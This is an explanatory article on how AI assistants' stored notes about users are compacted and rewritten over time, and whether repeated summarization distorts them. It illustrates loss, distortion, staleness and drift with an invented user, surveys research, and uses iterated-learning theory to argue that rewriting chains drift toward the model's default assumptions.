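# Does repeated summarization of user memories distort them?

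## How assistants store and rewrite what they know about a user

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a language model, a program that produces text in reply to the text it receives. The model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. For the assistant to take into account that a user is vegetarian or has moved house, its maker has to keep notes about that user outside the model and supply them whenever a new conversation starts. Companies call these notes the assistant's memory. Language models usually write the notes and, in many products, also rewrite them over months or years to keep them short and up to date. Any rewrite can drop information. It is harder to tell whether rewriting also distorts what the notes say about the user, and whether it does so in the same way each time.

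An assistant can't always give the model every past conversation, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Engineers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a guide for developers, puts the limit for GPT-5 at 272,000 tokens of input, or very roughly 200,000 English words. OpenAI warns that even a window of that size can fill up with stale and redundant material, which makes the model slower, more expensive and more prone to mistakes.

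### From a conversation to a prompt

The steps are easier to follow with a particular person in view. The user below is invented. Over three months this person told an assistant the following:

- January: "I'm a retired army engineer. Mostly I knit."
- January: "Tea, if there's a choice, but I don't mind much."
- February: "I've failed that course twice now."
- February: the user asked for antibiotics for a cold, in the belief that antibiotics cure colds. The assistant replied that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics do not work on viruses.
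- March: "Never give me more than seven bullet points."
- March: "I moved to Lyon this month."

The engineer never mentions age, gender or family. The *raw record* is the full text of the conversations containing the engineer's remarks, including the assistant's replies, before any model has rewritten it.

Next, in *extraction*, software (normally another call to a language model) picks short statements about the user out of a conversation and stores them. From the January chats it might take "retired army engineer", "knits" and "mildly prefers tea". Extraction can also include inferences. Gemini Enterprise, the business version of Google's assistant, infers a user's stylistic preferences and location, according to Google's *Configure personalization and memory*.

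The extracted statements go into the *memory store*, the text about a user that an assistant keeps between sessions. It can be a list, a folder of short files or a few paragraphs of prose. As the store grows, two kinds of rewriting keep it manageable. *Compaction* replaces a long text with a shorter summary so that it fits a size limit. In the method OpenAI describes for developers, the software keeps the last few turns of a conversation word for word and replaces everything older with a generated summary, which the sample instructions cap at 200 words. *Consolidation* merges new material into existing memories by rewriting them. When the engineer announces the move to Lyon, the model has to add or change a sentence about where the engineer lives. If the store is one block of prose, the model may well rewrite the whole block, including the parts about tea and knitting.

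Finally, when the engineer opens a new conversation, the software inserts the stored notes, or those that seem relevant, into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. When the engineer asks for weekend ideas, the assistant suggests wool shops in Lyon. Some assistants can also search old chats, but the model often has only the notes, and a false note looks the same as a true one.

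### The update rule

Call one round of compaction or consolidation a *pass*. Passes form a *chain* when each one takes the previous output as its input. The rule that makes a chain fits on one line:

new summary = rewrite(old summary, newest conversation)

The summary after conversation t is Sₜ = R(Sₜ₋₁, Cₜ), where Cₜ is that conversation and R is the model together with its instructions. The alternative is to summarize all the raw conversations again each time, so that Sₜ = R(C₁, C₂, …, Cₜ).

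Even if both rules use the same model, after ten conversations the engineer's remark about tea has gone through ten rewrites in the chain but only one in the fresh summary. Suppose the third pass turns "mildly prefers tea" into "loves tea". The fourth pass receives "loves tea" and no copy of the January conversation, so the mistake stays unless the engineer brings up tea again. A fresh summary might contain the same mistake, even every time if the model tends to overstate preferences, but each attempt starts from the engineer's own words.

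According to OpenAI, the drawbacks of summarizing include that subtle constraints can disappear and that a bad fact in a summary can "poison" what the assistant does later. Loss, where a fact goes missing, is different from distortion, where a summary includes a claim the raw record never supported. When each summary is written from the previous one, it can carry over either fault.

Developers accept the risk because a chain needs far less input than summarizing every conversation afresh. If each conversation is 5,000 tokens and the summary is 1,000, the hundredth update in a chain needs 6,000 tokens of input. A fresh summary at that point needs 500,000, and would have outgrown a 272,000-token window at the fifty-fifth conversation. Over all hundred updates, the chain takes in about 600,000 tokens, compared with about 25 million for fresh summaries. However, a pure chain never returns to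 the original conversations, so they can't be used to correct errors in the summary.

Some designs fall in between. A developer can summarize each conversation once, keep those summaries, and rebuild the overall summary of the user from them. Information is then rewritten only twice, however long the history gets. Alternatively, the software can edit individual entries without regenerating the others, so the others stay the same.

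### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do now

ChatGPT's memory began as a list of saved items and is now a summary that a model keeps rewriting. OpenAI's account of the change, *Dreaming*, dates the first version to April 2024. That version saved items during a conversation in response to strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something, and the items went stale. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that curates memories from many past chats without such a request. A much stronger version followed in 2026, and OpenAI now treats it as the foundation of memory for all users.

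OpenAI illustrates the process with an entry that changes from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July ..." once the trip is over. This small consolidation is sensible, but it relies on the date rather than on anything the user said. If the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the rewrite would replace a statement that was true when stored with a false one.

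OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes a summary that the company updates "continually", but gives no interval. It also doesn't specify whether each update starts from the old summary, the chats, or both. The Singapore example suggests that the old entry is at least one of the inputs, which would make ChatGPT's memory partly a chain. Users can switch back to the older list of separate items where that option is available.

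In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's memory, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between the 2025 and 2026 systems, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The tests that OpenAI describes score the assistant's replies, for instance whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. A memory store could do well on them and still contain claims about the user that no chat supports, as long as no test question involved those claims.

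Anthropic has moved the other way, from a daily summary toward separate topic files. Its older system wrote a synthesis of the user's whole chat history, except for chats inside projects (separate workspaces with their own memory), and updated it every 24 hours. Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, still describes that system for some Enterprise customers. For everyone else, the company announced a replacement on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Claude now adds topics to memory during the chat "instead of summarizing conversations after they end", according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, and each topic is a short file. In principle, this should expose an old fact to fewer rewrites,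 since news about a deadline gives the model no reason to change a file about knitting. Anthropic does not explain how the model revises a file when news on the same topic arrives. Inside projects, Claude still generates a summary at the end of each day, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*.

The two Anthropic systems also differ in whether deleting a conversation removes the notes drawn from it. Under the old system, deleting a conversation removed its content from the synthesis within a day. That would be consistent with software rebuilding the synthesis from stored conversations or their summaries, though Anthropic does not say so explicitly. Under the new system, a memory entry remains after the user deletes the source conversation or the conversation expires, so the entry can outlast the only evidence for it. Similarly, deleting a ChatGPT chat does not automatically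 delete a saved memory that came from it.

Google offers both a plain list of saved information and something closer to a summary. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a list of what users type in or ask Gemini to remember ("Remember that I don't own a car"), and users can edit or delete each item. Gemini also uses past chats to personalize its answers, a setting that Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes as on by default. Google's help index now includes a page on viewing and managing a "memory summary". Users can also delete the stored chats themselves and change how long Google keeps them before deleting them automatically.

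A chain of summaries can also run from one company's assistant to another's. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) describes an import tool for people switching from a rival assistant. The user copies a suggested prompt into the old assistant, which summarizes what it holds about the user, and that summary goes into Gemini. Anthropic offers a similar import tool, which is experimental. If the engineer switched this way, the new assistant would receive a year of notes as a single model-written text, without the original conversations unless the engineer moved those too.

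All three companies let users see and correct at least part of what they store, but users don't always see the stored text itself. Claude's settings page lists the topic files, which users can open and edit. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's summary page is a "high-level view" that can leave out details, and the option "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant less likely to bring up a subject but doesn't delete its source. Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* (2026) describes an unreleased feature, found in the code of Google's app, that would send Gemini the question "What do you know about me?" and show its answer, so users would be checking newly generated text rather than the stored notes.

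### Five days of rewriting at Google DeepMind

Companies rarely publish the instructions behind their memory systems, but *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for its own. The study tested how personalization affects people who seek advice from a chatbot. Its analysis covers 992 participants, each of whom had a 15- to 20-minute conversation about personal relationships on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the control condition, the chatbot carried nothing over between days. In the survey condition, it received a fixed summary of a questionnaire the participant had filled in beforehand. In the memory condition, it received a cumulative summary of the earlier conversations, which a model regenerated at the end of each day.

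After the first conversation, the researchers prompted the model to write a section of information about the user and a "factual, neutral summary" of the conversation. They wanted details such as "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" rather than "likes fondue". From the second day on, they added the previous summary and the latest transcript to the prompt and told the model to integrate the older information with the new. The input no longer included earlier transcripts, so by the fifth conversation anything a participant had said on the first day had gone through four rewrites.

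The memory prompt sets no length limit, so the pressure to compress was probably lighter than in a product with millions of users. It also gives the model no rule for handling conflicts between old and new information, and no way to mark guesses. In the survey condition, however, Akbulut and colleagues told the model not to infer sensitive attributes, to use only what the participant had provided, and to flag contradictions. OpenAI's developer guide also has the model label uncertain facts as unverified. If the invented engineer had taken part, the memory prompt would have let the model either keep "failed that course twice" as a fact about a course or turn it into a remark about confidence.

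Akbulut and colleagues report no check of whether the summaries were accurate, such as a comparison with the transcripts. They ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and inspected the conversations to make sure that personalization was working as intended. They also asked participants how personalized the chatbot felt, including whether it seemed to know them well, and the memory condition scored about 0.8 of a point above the control on a seven-point scale. This is evidence that the summaries reached the conversation and that people noticed, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because participants saw only the replies, not the summaries.

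The number of personal disclosures in participants' messages rose over the five days in every condition, and rose faster in the memory condition. This finding was exploratory and the effect was small. If it holds up, the two inputs to each summary update are not independent, because the old summary shapes the chatbot's replies, the replies influence what the user says next, and the transcript of that exchange goes into the next summary.

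## Loss, noise, distortion and drift

Suppose that after five passes the invented engineer's memory store reads: "Retired army engineer living in Lyon. Loves tea. Has failed a course twice. Wants no more than seven bullet points." The raw record mentions knitting, but the store no longer does. A missing fact like this is a *loss*. "Loves tea" is a *distortion* because it supports a belief about the user that the raw record does not. The engineer's actual words were "Tea, if there's a choice, but I don't mind much."

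Here, a text supports a belief if a careful reader who had only that text would be justified in holding the belief, even if no sentence states it outright. In the notation of the update rule, the raw record is C₁, …, Cₜ and the store is Sₜ. B(X) is the set of beliefs about the user that a text X supports. Losses are facts in B(C₁, …, Cₜ) that B(Sₜ) lacks, and distortions are beliefs in B(Sₜ) that B(C₁, …, Cₜ) lacks. One rewrite can cause both. For example, "loves tea" adds a strong preference and removes "I don't mind much". When counting, it is simpler to record such a case once, as an altered fact.

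*Noise* and *drift* are patterns across many changes, so a single entry can't show either. We can tell them apart by choosing a direction beforehand, such as "toward stronger preferences", and scoring each altered fact +1 if it moved that way and −1 if it moved the opposite way. Dₜ is the total after t passes. Noise is change with no consistent direction, so Dₜ averaged over many stores stays near zero even if errors accumulate. Drift is distortion that grows over passes in a consistent direction, so the average Dₜ keeps rising with t. A single store is weak evidence, because ten alterations in random directions typically leave the total about three away from zero. A store is biased but not drifting if the first pass overstates every preference and later passes only copy the result.

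### Faithful to what?

Research on summarization distinguishes two standards. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source, and factuality as agreement with what is known about the world. A summary can meet one standard and fail the other. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a passage states that water has a smell, and a model summarizing it writes that water is odorless, which is true but unfaithful to the passage. For notes about a user, factuality means agreement with what is true of that person. The notes could also be judged by a third standard, which is how well they suit the use the assistant will make of them.

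Users presumably care most about whether the memories are accurate about them. But a company has little to check that against except what the user typed, and judging by that standard would count the user's own errors as distortions caused by rewriting. If the engineer reported failing the course twice but really failed three times, "failed twice" is still the right note to keep.

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) judges a memory by its fitness for use. A memory is valid for a given question only if it is current, correct and applicable in that context. This handles preferences that hold only under certain conditions, and it helps to settle how much detail a note needs. If it were the main standard, though, some falsehoods would go unnoticed, as they could in OpenAI's tests, because nobody knows all the future questions when the model writes the note. Some users might also find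 a flattering note useful even if it is inaccurate.

The raw record is the better main standard because anyone with access to the conversations can check against it. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, made roughly this comparison for 2,050 memory entries from people who donated their ChatGPT data. A language model rated how well the user's history supported each entry. It judged 77% of entries to be stated or paraphrased, 14% logically inferred, 5% weakly supported and 4% unsupported. However, the history included earlier memory entries, which a strict comparison would leave out because a false entry could count as support for a later one. The entries also came from ChatGPT's saved-memory tool, so the figures are better evidence about extraction than about repeated rewriting.

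Even a strict comparison can't detect that the engineer was joking, or was asking on behalf of a friend. The record also contains the assistant's replies, which can include guesses about the user. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested how memory systems handle unconfirmed claims by adding false details about simulated users to the assistant's replies, which the users never confirmed. On the shorter of two datasets, five memory systems ignored between 45% and 81% of these details and stored the rest. A sensible rule is not to treat the assistant's remarks about a user as evidence until the user confirms them.

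### Outdated notes and planted ones

An entry is *stale* if it was once true and no longer is. If the engineer moves to Lille and never mentions it, "lives in Lyon" is stale, but it isn't a distortion, because the raw record still supports it. If the engineer instead mentions setting up electricity in a new flat in Lille, a careful reader of the whole record would no longer conclude that they live in Lyon. If the entry remains, it is both stale and a distortion.

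Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, formally define the harder version, which they call implicit conflict. A later message, combined with ordinary world knowledge, makes an earlier belief untenable, but no message explicitly negates or corrects that belief. In their example, a user cycles to work every day and months later reports a broken leg. An assistant that keeps planning bicycle commutes has missed the conflict, but permanently deleting the memory of cycling would also be a mistake, because the user may cycle again once the leg heals. The best model they tested scored 55.2% across 400 such scenarios.

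An entry can also be both stale and distorted. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) fed two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, constructed conversations that each included an early, tentative remark that a colleague, Alice, had administrator access. When the same conversation later included a correction, both products updated the memory. When Alice's access changed but the conversation didn't mention it, both products kept a confident statement, in all four test conversations, that Alice had been promoted. The rewriting made the tentative remark sound certain, but it didn't cause the staleness, because the conversations contained no information about the change.

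Tampering means that someone deliberately plants or changes a memory. Users who edit their own notes are not tampering, because the edit is a new statement that belongs in the raw record. A planted note and a botched summary can be word for word the same, and *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) simulates both by inserting false text into an agent's memory. In one case, a customer has returned defective headphones and asked about a refund, but in the false summary the customer kept them and wants a replacement. Only provenance, a stored note of where a memory came from, could show which kind of fault occurred. The paper's term for the faulty summary is "summary-drift", but a single wrong consolidation is a distortion because the error has not grown over repeated passes.

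### Hard cases from the engineer's record

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a summary can be factually supported and still omit a qualification needed to preserve the source's meaning. Take a store that reads "Retired army engineer. Failed a course twice. Never more than seven bullet points." Every sentence is accurate, but a reader would reasonably suppose that engineering is still the person's main interest. The raw record rules that out, because it also includes "Mostly I knit." A sentence-by-sentence check would pass this store despite the omission.

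Every omission may change a reader's impression a little, but it counts as distortion only if the shorter text supports a belief that the full record doesn't. Omitting the knitting is distortion because it gives the reader grounds for a wrong belief, while omitting the bullet-point rule only leaves the reader not knowing how long the engineer likes lists to be.

A summary can distort a memory by keeping a user's mistake and dropping the correction. In the February request for antibiotics, the entry "believes antibiotics cure colds" was accurate until the assistant replied. After that, the record doesn't show what the engineer believes, so both that entry and the kinder "understands that antibiotics don't work on viruses" are distortions. A faithful note would record that the engineer asked for antibiotics and the assistant explained that they don't work on viruses. This takes more words than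 either distortion, which is a problem when the model has to meet a size limit.

Merging details can similarly distort a memory. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) lists "conflation", the inappropriate combination of separate pieces of information, as a type of summary error. Here, a summary might say the engineer "failed an army engineering course twice", although the engineer never named the course.

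Suppose the store makes a lucky guess and adds "has grandchildren" for the engineer, who does have them but never mentioned family. The entry is true of the engineer but distorts the raw record. A close parallel in the philosophy of memory is what Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, calls veridical confabulation, in which an unreliable process happens to produce an accurate memory. The entry should still count as an error because the same process runs on everyone else. If a model wrote "has grandchildren" for 1,000 retired knitters and 700 had them, the other 300 would have a false note that looked exactly like the true ones.

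Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that much of the unsupported content that summarizers add is true, and argued that it can supply useful background. That argument holds for public facts about a city or a company, but what a model adds about a private individual is mostly a guess based on similar people.

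**The hardened preference.** "Mildly prefers tea" might become "prefers tea", then "drinks only tea", then "refuses coffee". The preference has grown stronger and turned into an objection to coffee, which the engineer never mentioned. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates drift with a similar sequence, in which "I like mild spicy food" ends up as "loves very spicy food" and the assistant suggests ghost pepper wings. That sequence is a made-up illustration, so it is not evidence that models intensify preferences. In another made-up example, from *MemFail* (2026), the wording gets weaker: "deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts".

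In both examples, a model drops a qualifier. Dropping "mildly" or "probably" makes a claim stronger, while dropping "deathly" makes it weaker. A model that dropped qualifiers indiscriminately would therefore make a record full of hedges more certain, even if it had no bias toward strong claims.

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, measured how often hedges disappear when models compress short notes. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight notes into 25 words. When the hedge was in parentheses, the claim kept its hedge 21% of the time, became a bare fact (a distortion) 28% of the time and vanished (a loss) 52% of the time, with figures rounded. When the hedge was in a separate labelled field, bare facts fell to 11% but vanished claims fell only to 45%, so the same fix can affect distortion and loss quite differently. These were single compressions under severe limits, and they don't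 show what happens over a chain of summaries. *FACTWASH* (2026) points out that an ordinary factuality score counts a claim stripped of its hedge as correct.

### Other ways to sort the errors

Published taxonomies use some of the same words for different things. *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, a 2026 conference paper by Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, divides memory failures into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. Three annotators applied these categories to a model's answers to 500 questions about past conversations and agreed closely. "Omission" here covers cases where the model admits it failed to find the information. "Confabulation" can occur even when the right answer is in the text the model received. Both categories describe the model's answers, so either could occur even if the stored memories were perfect.

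*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) separates errors in storing memories from errors in using them. The researchers sorted every answer that got the source of a memory wrong by whether the retrieved memory still contained the source. Storage losses grew as systems compressed more aggressively, while failures to use information that was present stayed roughly constant across systems.

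| Work | Main categories | What they sort |
|---|---|---|
| Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya | Commission, omission, distortion, confabulation | Answers to questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Fabrication, errors, conflicts, omissions | Stored entries, updates and answers |
| *MemFail* | Summary, storage, retrieval and reasoning failures | The step that went wrong |
| Lam and colleagues | Semantic drift, hallucination, obsolescence, poisoning and others | Threats to a memory system |

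Chen and colleagues count outdated memories as hallucinations, whereas Lam and colleagues put them in a separate category. Lam and colleagues define drift as any gradual departure from the truth and propose to measure it as a distance between texts. Because a distance has no direction, accumulating noise would also count as drift by that definition. Finding a consistent direction requires collecting many errors and counting how many go each way.

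### When the losses lean one way

Dropping facts can distort a record even if every surviving fact is intact, provided the losses are not random. This is *selective omission*. In an invented example, a longer record has 40 facts about the engineer, 20 that fit a stereotype of retired soldiers and 20 that contradict it. After five passes, 18 facts are intact, 12 are missing and 10 are altered.

| Facts in the raw record | Number | Missing | Still present, intact or altered | Retention |
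|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the stereotype | 20 | 2 | 18 | 90% |
| Contradict it | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Half of the facts in the raw record fit the stereotype, compared with 18 of the 28 that survived (64%). If the 12 lost facts had disappeared at random, the chance that two or fewer of them would fit the stereotype is about 0.7%.

The alterations are separate evidence. Of the 10 altered facts, 9 moved toward the stereotype. If each had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of at least 9 moving toward it would be (10 + 1)/2¹⁰ = 11/1,024, or about 1%.

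Now suppose the same five passes lose six facts from each side, and five alterations go toward the stereotype and five away from it. Retention is 70% on both sides and the surviving facts split 14 to 14, so this is noise. As before, 18 facts are intact, 12 are missing and 10 are altered, so a score that counted only intact facts would give both stores 45%.

The 1% figure assumes that the ten alterations are independent, which they may not be. If an early pass adds "traditional military man" and later passes adjust nine other facts to match, the nine changes are closer to one error than to nine. The losses could also be uneven because any summary has to leave something out and the contradicting facts may have been trivial. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records, therefore judges separately whether a fact belongs in the summary and whether it appears there.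 It learns what belongs from past summaries by clinicians. If past summaries of user memories had dropped the same contradicting facts, this method would learn to treat such facts as unimportant.

A count taken only after the fifth pass also can't establish drift. The nine changes may have accumulated over the five passes, which would be drift, or they may all have appeared in the first pass, which would mean that the first summary was biased and the other four passes copied it.

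## The argument that repeated rewriting converges on the rewriter's assumptions

There is a theoretical reason to expect drift, and it predicts the direction as well. It concerns the *model prior*, which is what a model would assume about a user or a task if it had no record. Suppose a model with no other information would guess that anyone who asks for tea loves it. A long enough chain should then turn "mildly prefers tea" into "loves tea". The argument has four premises:

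1. Each pass loses some information about the user.
2. The model fills the gaps, or selects what to keep, according to its prior.
3. The next pass receives only the previous output.
4. No independent evidence about the user corrects the result.

If all four conditions hold, each rewrite weakens the influence of the raw record and applies the prior again. The memory store eventually reflects the prior regardless of what the user said, so two users with opposite tastes end up with much the same notes.

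### Iterated learning

The argument comes from research on how languages change. In *iterated learning*, each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner, as children learn a language from adults who were once children themselves. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule. A learner starts with a prior P(h), the probability of each hypothesis h before any evidence. After seeing data d, the learner gives h the probability

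P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d),

where P(d | h) is the probability of that data if h is true. The learner then draws one hypothesis at random according to these updated probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

In a memory store, the hypothesis is a picture of the user and the data is the summary. At each pass, the model reads the old summary, infers a picture of the user, and writes a new summary from that picture.

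The proof is short. Suppose that at some point the chance that a learner holds hypothesis h is exactly P(h). That learner then produces data d with probability P(d). The next learner sees d and picks h with probability P(h | d), so the overall chance of picking h is the sum over all possible data:

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h).

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. Once the chain's distribution matches the prior, it therefore stays there. A standard theorem about Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before, shows that the distribution also converges to the prior from any starting point, and that the difference between the two shrinks geometrically.

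The argument requires that all learners share the same prior and the same way of producing data, and that each learns only from the one before. They must also judge correctly how likely each hypothesis is to produce given data. The chain must be able to move between any two hypotheses and must not alternate in a fixed cycle. Griffiths and Kalish call a state that a chain enters and never leaves a "sink". A chain with several sinks gets stuck in one of them, and the starting point affects which one.

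For learners who draw at random, the amount of data passed along affects only how fast the chain reaches the prior, so a memory store with a larger size limit would reach it more slowly. But if transmission were perfect, so that every picture of the user led to a summary that no other picture could have produced, the chain would never leave its starting point.

### Drawing at random or choosing the likeliest

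The result changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of drawing one at random. Suppose there are only two hypotheses about the engineer, "loves tea" and "mildly prefers tea", and the wording of a summary points to the wrong one 10% of the time. The prior probability of "loves tea" is 70%. If the model draws at random and starts from "mildly prefers tea", its chance of choosing "loves tea" is 28% after one pass and almost 70% after ten.

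A model that always chooses the likeliest picture behaves differently. One summary that points to a mild preference outweighs a 70% prior for "loves tea", so the model follows the wording. It switches pictures only when the wording is misleading, which is equally likely in both directions, so in the long run it chooses each picture half the time. With a 95% prior, no single summary is enough to change the model's choice, and it writes "loves tea" at every pass. The table gives the long-run chance of "loves tea" in this example, calculated with Griffiths and Kalish's formulas.

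| Prior for "loves tea" | Model draws at random | Model chooses the likeliest | Chooses the likeliest, and 20% of summaries omit how strong the preference is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 50% | 78% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 78% |
| 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, the model uses its default whenever the summary doesn't include the relevant information, so even a slight lean of 55% leads to "loves tea" 78% of the time. A chain can therefore exaggerate a weak assumption, and its end state may not show how strong the assumption was.

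Ren, Guo and colleagues apply the likeliest-choice version to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. Under their assumptions, a long chain settles on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior, unless some interaction with the world rules that hypothesis out. Griffiths and Kalish reached a weaker conclusion, that the chain favors hypotheses with high prior probability. In the tea example with a 70% prior, the chain never settles.

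### A worked formula

A simpler version uses one number for each belief. Let m(t) be how strongly the store suggests that the engineer likes tea after t passes, on a scale from 0 to 10, and let p be the model's prior on the same scale. Each pass keeps a share w of the old value and takes the rest from the prior:

m(t+1) = w m(t) + (1 − w) p

Subtracting p from both sides gives

m(t+1) − p = w (m(t) − p),

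so each pass multiplies the distance from the prior by w. After t passes,

m(t) − p = wᵗ (m(0) − p).

With w = 0.9, ten passes leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original distance. If the engineer's words support a 2 and the model's prior is 7, those passes move the store from 2 to about 5.3. Even a small shift per pass adds up. With w = 0.99, the store keeps about 90% of the distance after ten passes, but less than 3% after a year of daily passes.

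Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, derived an equation of this form for serial reproduction, in which each person reproduces from memory what the previous person produced. In their model w depends on two variances, the noise in what a person perceives and the spread of that person's prior:

w = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance)

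A w of 0.9 means that the noise variance is one ninth of the prior variance. More noise lowers w, and a vaguer prior raises it. Their equation has a random term, so single chains keep fluctuating and only the average across chains follows the simple formula. They also trained two groups of people on drawings of fish, with a different average width for each group, and then ran chains of recall within each group. The group trained on wider fish ended with wider fish, as the theory predicts, but both groups ended below the averages they had learned.

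Under the formula, users above the prior move down and users below it move up, so a count of alterations "toward stronger preferences" could average zero across users even though every store was moving toward the prior. But each pass shrinks the gap between two users by the factor w, whatever p is. Two users who start 6 points apart would be about 2 points apart after ten passes. Researchers could look for this convergence without knowing the model's prior.

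Now suppose that each pass also rereads the raw record, whose true value is r, and gives it weight a:

m(t+1) = a r + (1 − a) [w m(t) + (1 − w) p]

The chain settles where the old and new values are equal. Calling that value m\* and collecting terms gives

m\* [1 − (1 − a) w] = a r + (1 − a)(1 − w) p.

With a = 0.2 and w = 0.9, this becomes 0.28 m\* = 0.2 r + 0.08 p, so

m\* ≈ 0.71 r + 0.29 p.

The chain settles about 71% of the way from the prior to the truth. For the engineer that is 3.4, whereas a pure chain would keep moving toward 7. Rereading limits the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the prior still enters at every pass. If the raw record had a weight of only 0.05, the chain would settle 34% of the way. This all assumes that the model reads the raw record without bias.

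### How well the premises fit a memory store

The first two premises treat each pass as inference, but a model can also copy. "Never more than seven bullet points" is short and easy to reproduce word for word, so its w may be close to 1. A qualifier such as "mildly" is easier to lose. Using a single w for the whole store is therefore a simplification. An instruction to preserve the user's wording should raise w, and if software edits only one entry, w is exactly 1 for the rest.

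A model also doesn't have to fill a gap. If it drops the tea remark altogether, the store is incomplete but not distorted. The prior can still affect later replies, because an assistant that finds nothing about tea in the notes may fall back on its default.

The second premise also doesn't specify what the prior is about. A model has assumptions about people, such as what retired army engineers do all day, and about tasks, such as what a user profile normally looks like. Its assumptions about people might lead it to change the engineer's knitting to woodworking. Because of its assumptions about profiles, it might put the career first and shorten the hobby to one word, as it would for a retired dancer. Both changes would be drift toward a model prior, but only the first involves a stereotype. Anyone who uses the argument to predict stereotyping therefore has to show separately that the prior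 contains the stereotype. They also need to measure the prior before running the chain, since otherwise they could call any end state "the prior".

Convergence on the prior also requires the model to interpret a summary the same way when reading it as when writing it. Suppose it writes "likes tea" for a mild preference and later reads the phrase as a somewhat stronger one, adding b points at each pass. The formula becomes m(t+1) = w m(t) + (1 − w) p + b, and the chain settles at p + b/(1 − w). With w = 0.9, a shift of 0.2 points per pass moves the end state 2 points above the prior. The memory would still drift, but it would not settle at what the model assumes about people.

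The third premise fits a pure chain, but it fits less well where the software goes back to stored conversations. Product memories also differ from the theory because companies replace their models, and a new model may have different biases. According to *Iterated Learning* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, what happens when learners have different biases is an open question. In the simple formula with w = 0.9, though, ten passes by a new model move the store 65% of the way from its starting point to the new model's prior.

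A fixed size limit makes the third premise more damaging. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, showed that a slight, steady increase in the data each learner receives can preserve the original content indefinitely. In the formula, this corresponds to a w that rises with each pass. If the share taken from the prior starts at 10% and halves each time, about 81% of the original distance remains no matter how many passes follow. A store limited to a few hundred words can't keep growing in this way.

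The fourth premise is too strong, because every new conversation brings new evidence, but most of that evidence is unrelated to any given note. An engineer who asks about knitting patterns every week keeps correcting the notes on knitting, so those notes behave like the chain that rereads the record. The remark about tea came up only once, so no later conversation corrects the note about it. If the argument is right, facts that a user mentions only once should drift most.

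New evidence may also be less independent than it looks, because the notes influence the conversations that go into the next summary. If new remarks replace the raw record in the rereading example, and half of their weight only repeats what is already in the notes, the chain settles 56% of the way from the prior to the truth instead of 71%. Users can dispute a claim, which is the kind of interaction Ren and colleagues have in mind, but only if the claim appears in a reply or on a settings page.

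Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, point out that chains too short to converge still move toward the prior. A memory store that had moved only halfway toward the model's default assumptions would already misdescribe the user.

### Whether language models behave as the theory assumes

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, assumed that the theorem holds for a language model and ran chains to find the model's prior. In one task they told GPT-4, now an old model, a man's current age and asked how long he would live. Software then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made its next prediction from that. Other tasks covered coin flips, cause and effect, and everyday quantities such as baking times. Each task had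 100 chains of 12 steps.

Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the chains settled within 1 to 11 steps, depending on the task. They judged by eye that the resulting distributions resembled those earlier researchers had obtained from people. They also used the elicited prior to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about causes. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86, barely better than the 0.85 from a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72. These results modestly support the claim that the chains recovered something GPT-4 uses elsewhere.

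These chains also differ from a memory store because Zhu and Griffiths' software produced the data at each step from a known probability rule, as the theorem requires. In a memory store, the model writes the data itself, in free text that covers many facts at once.

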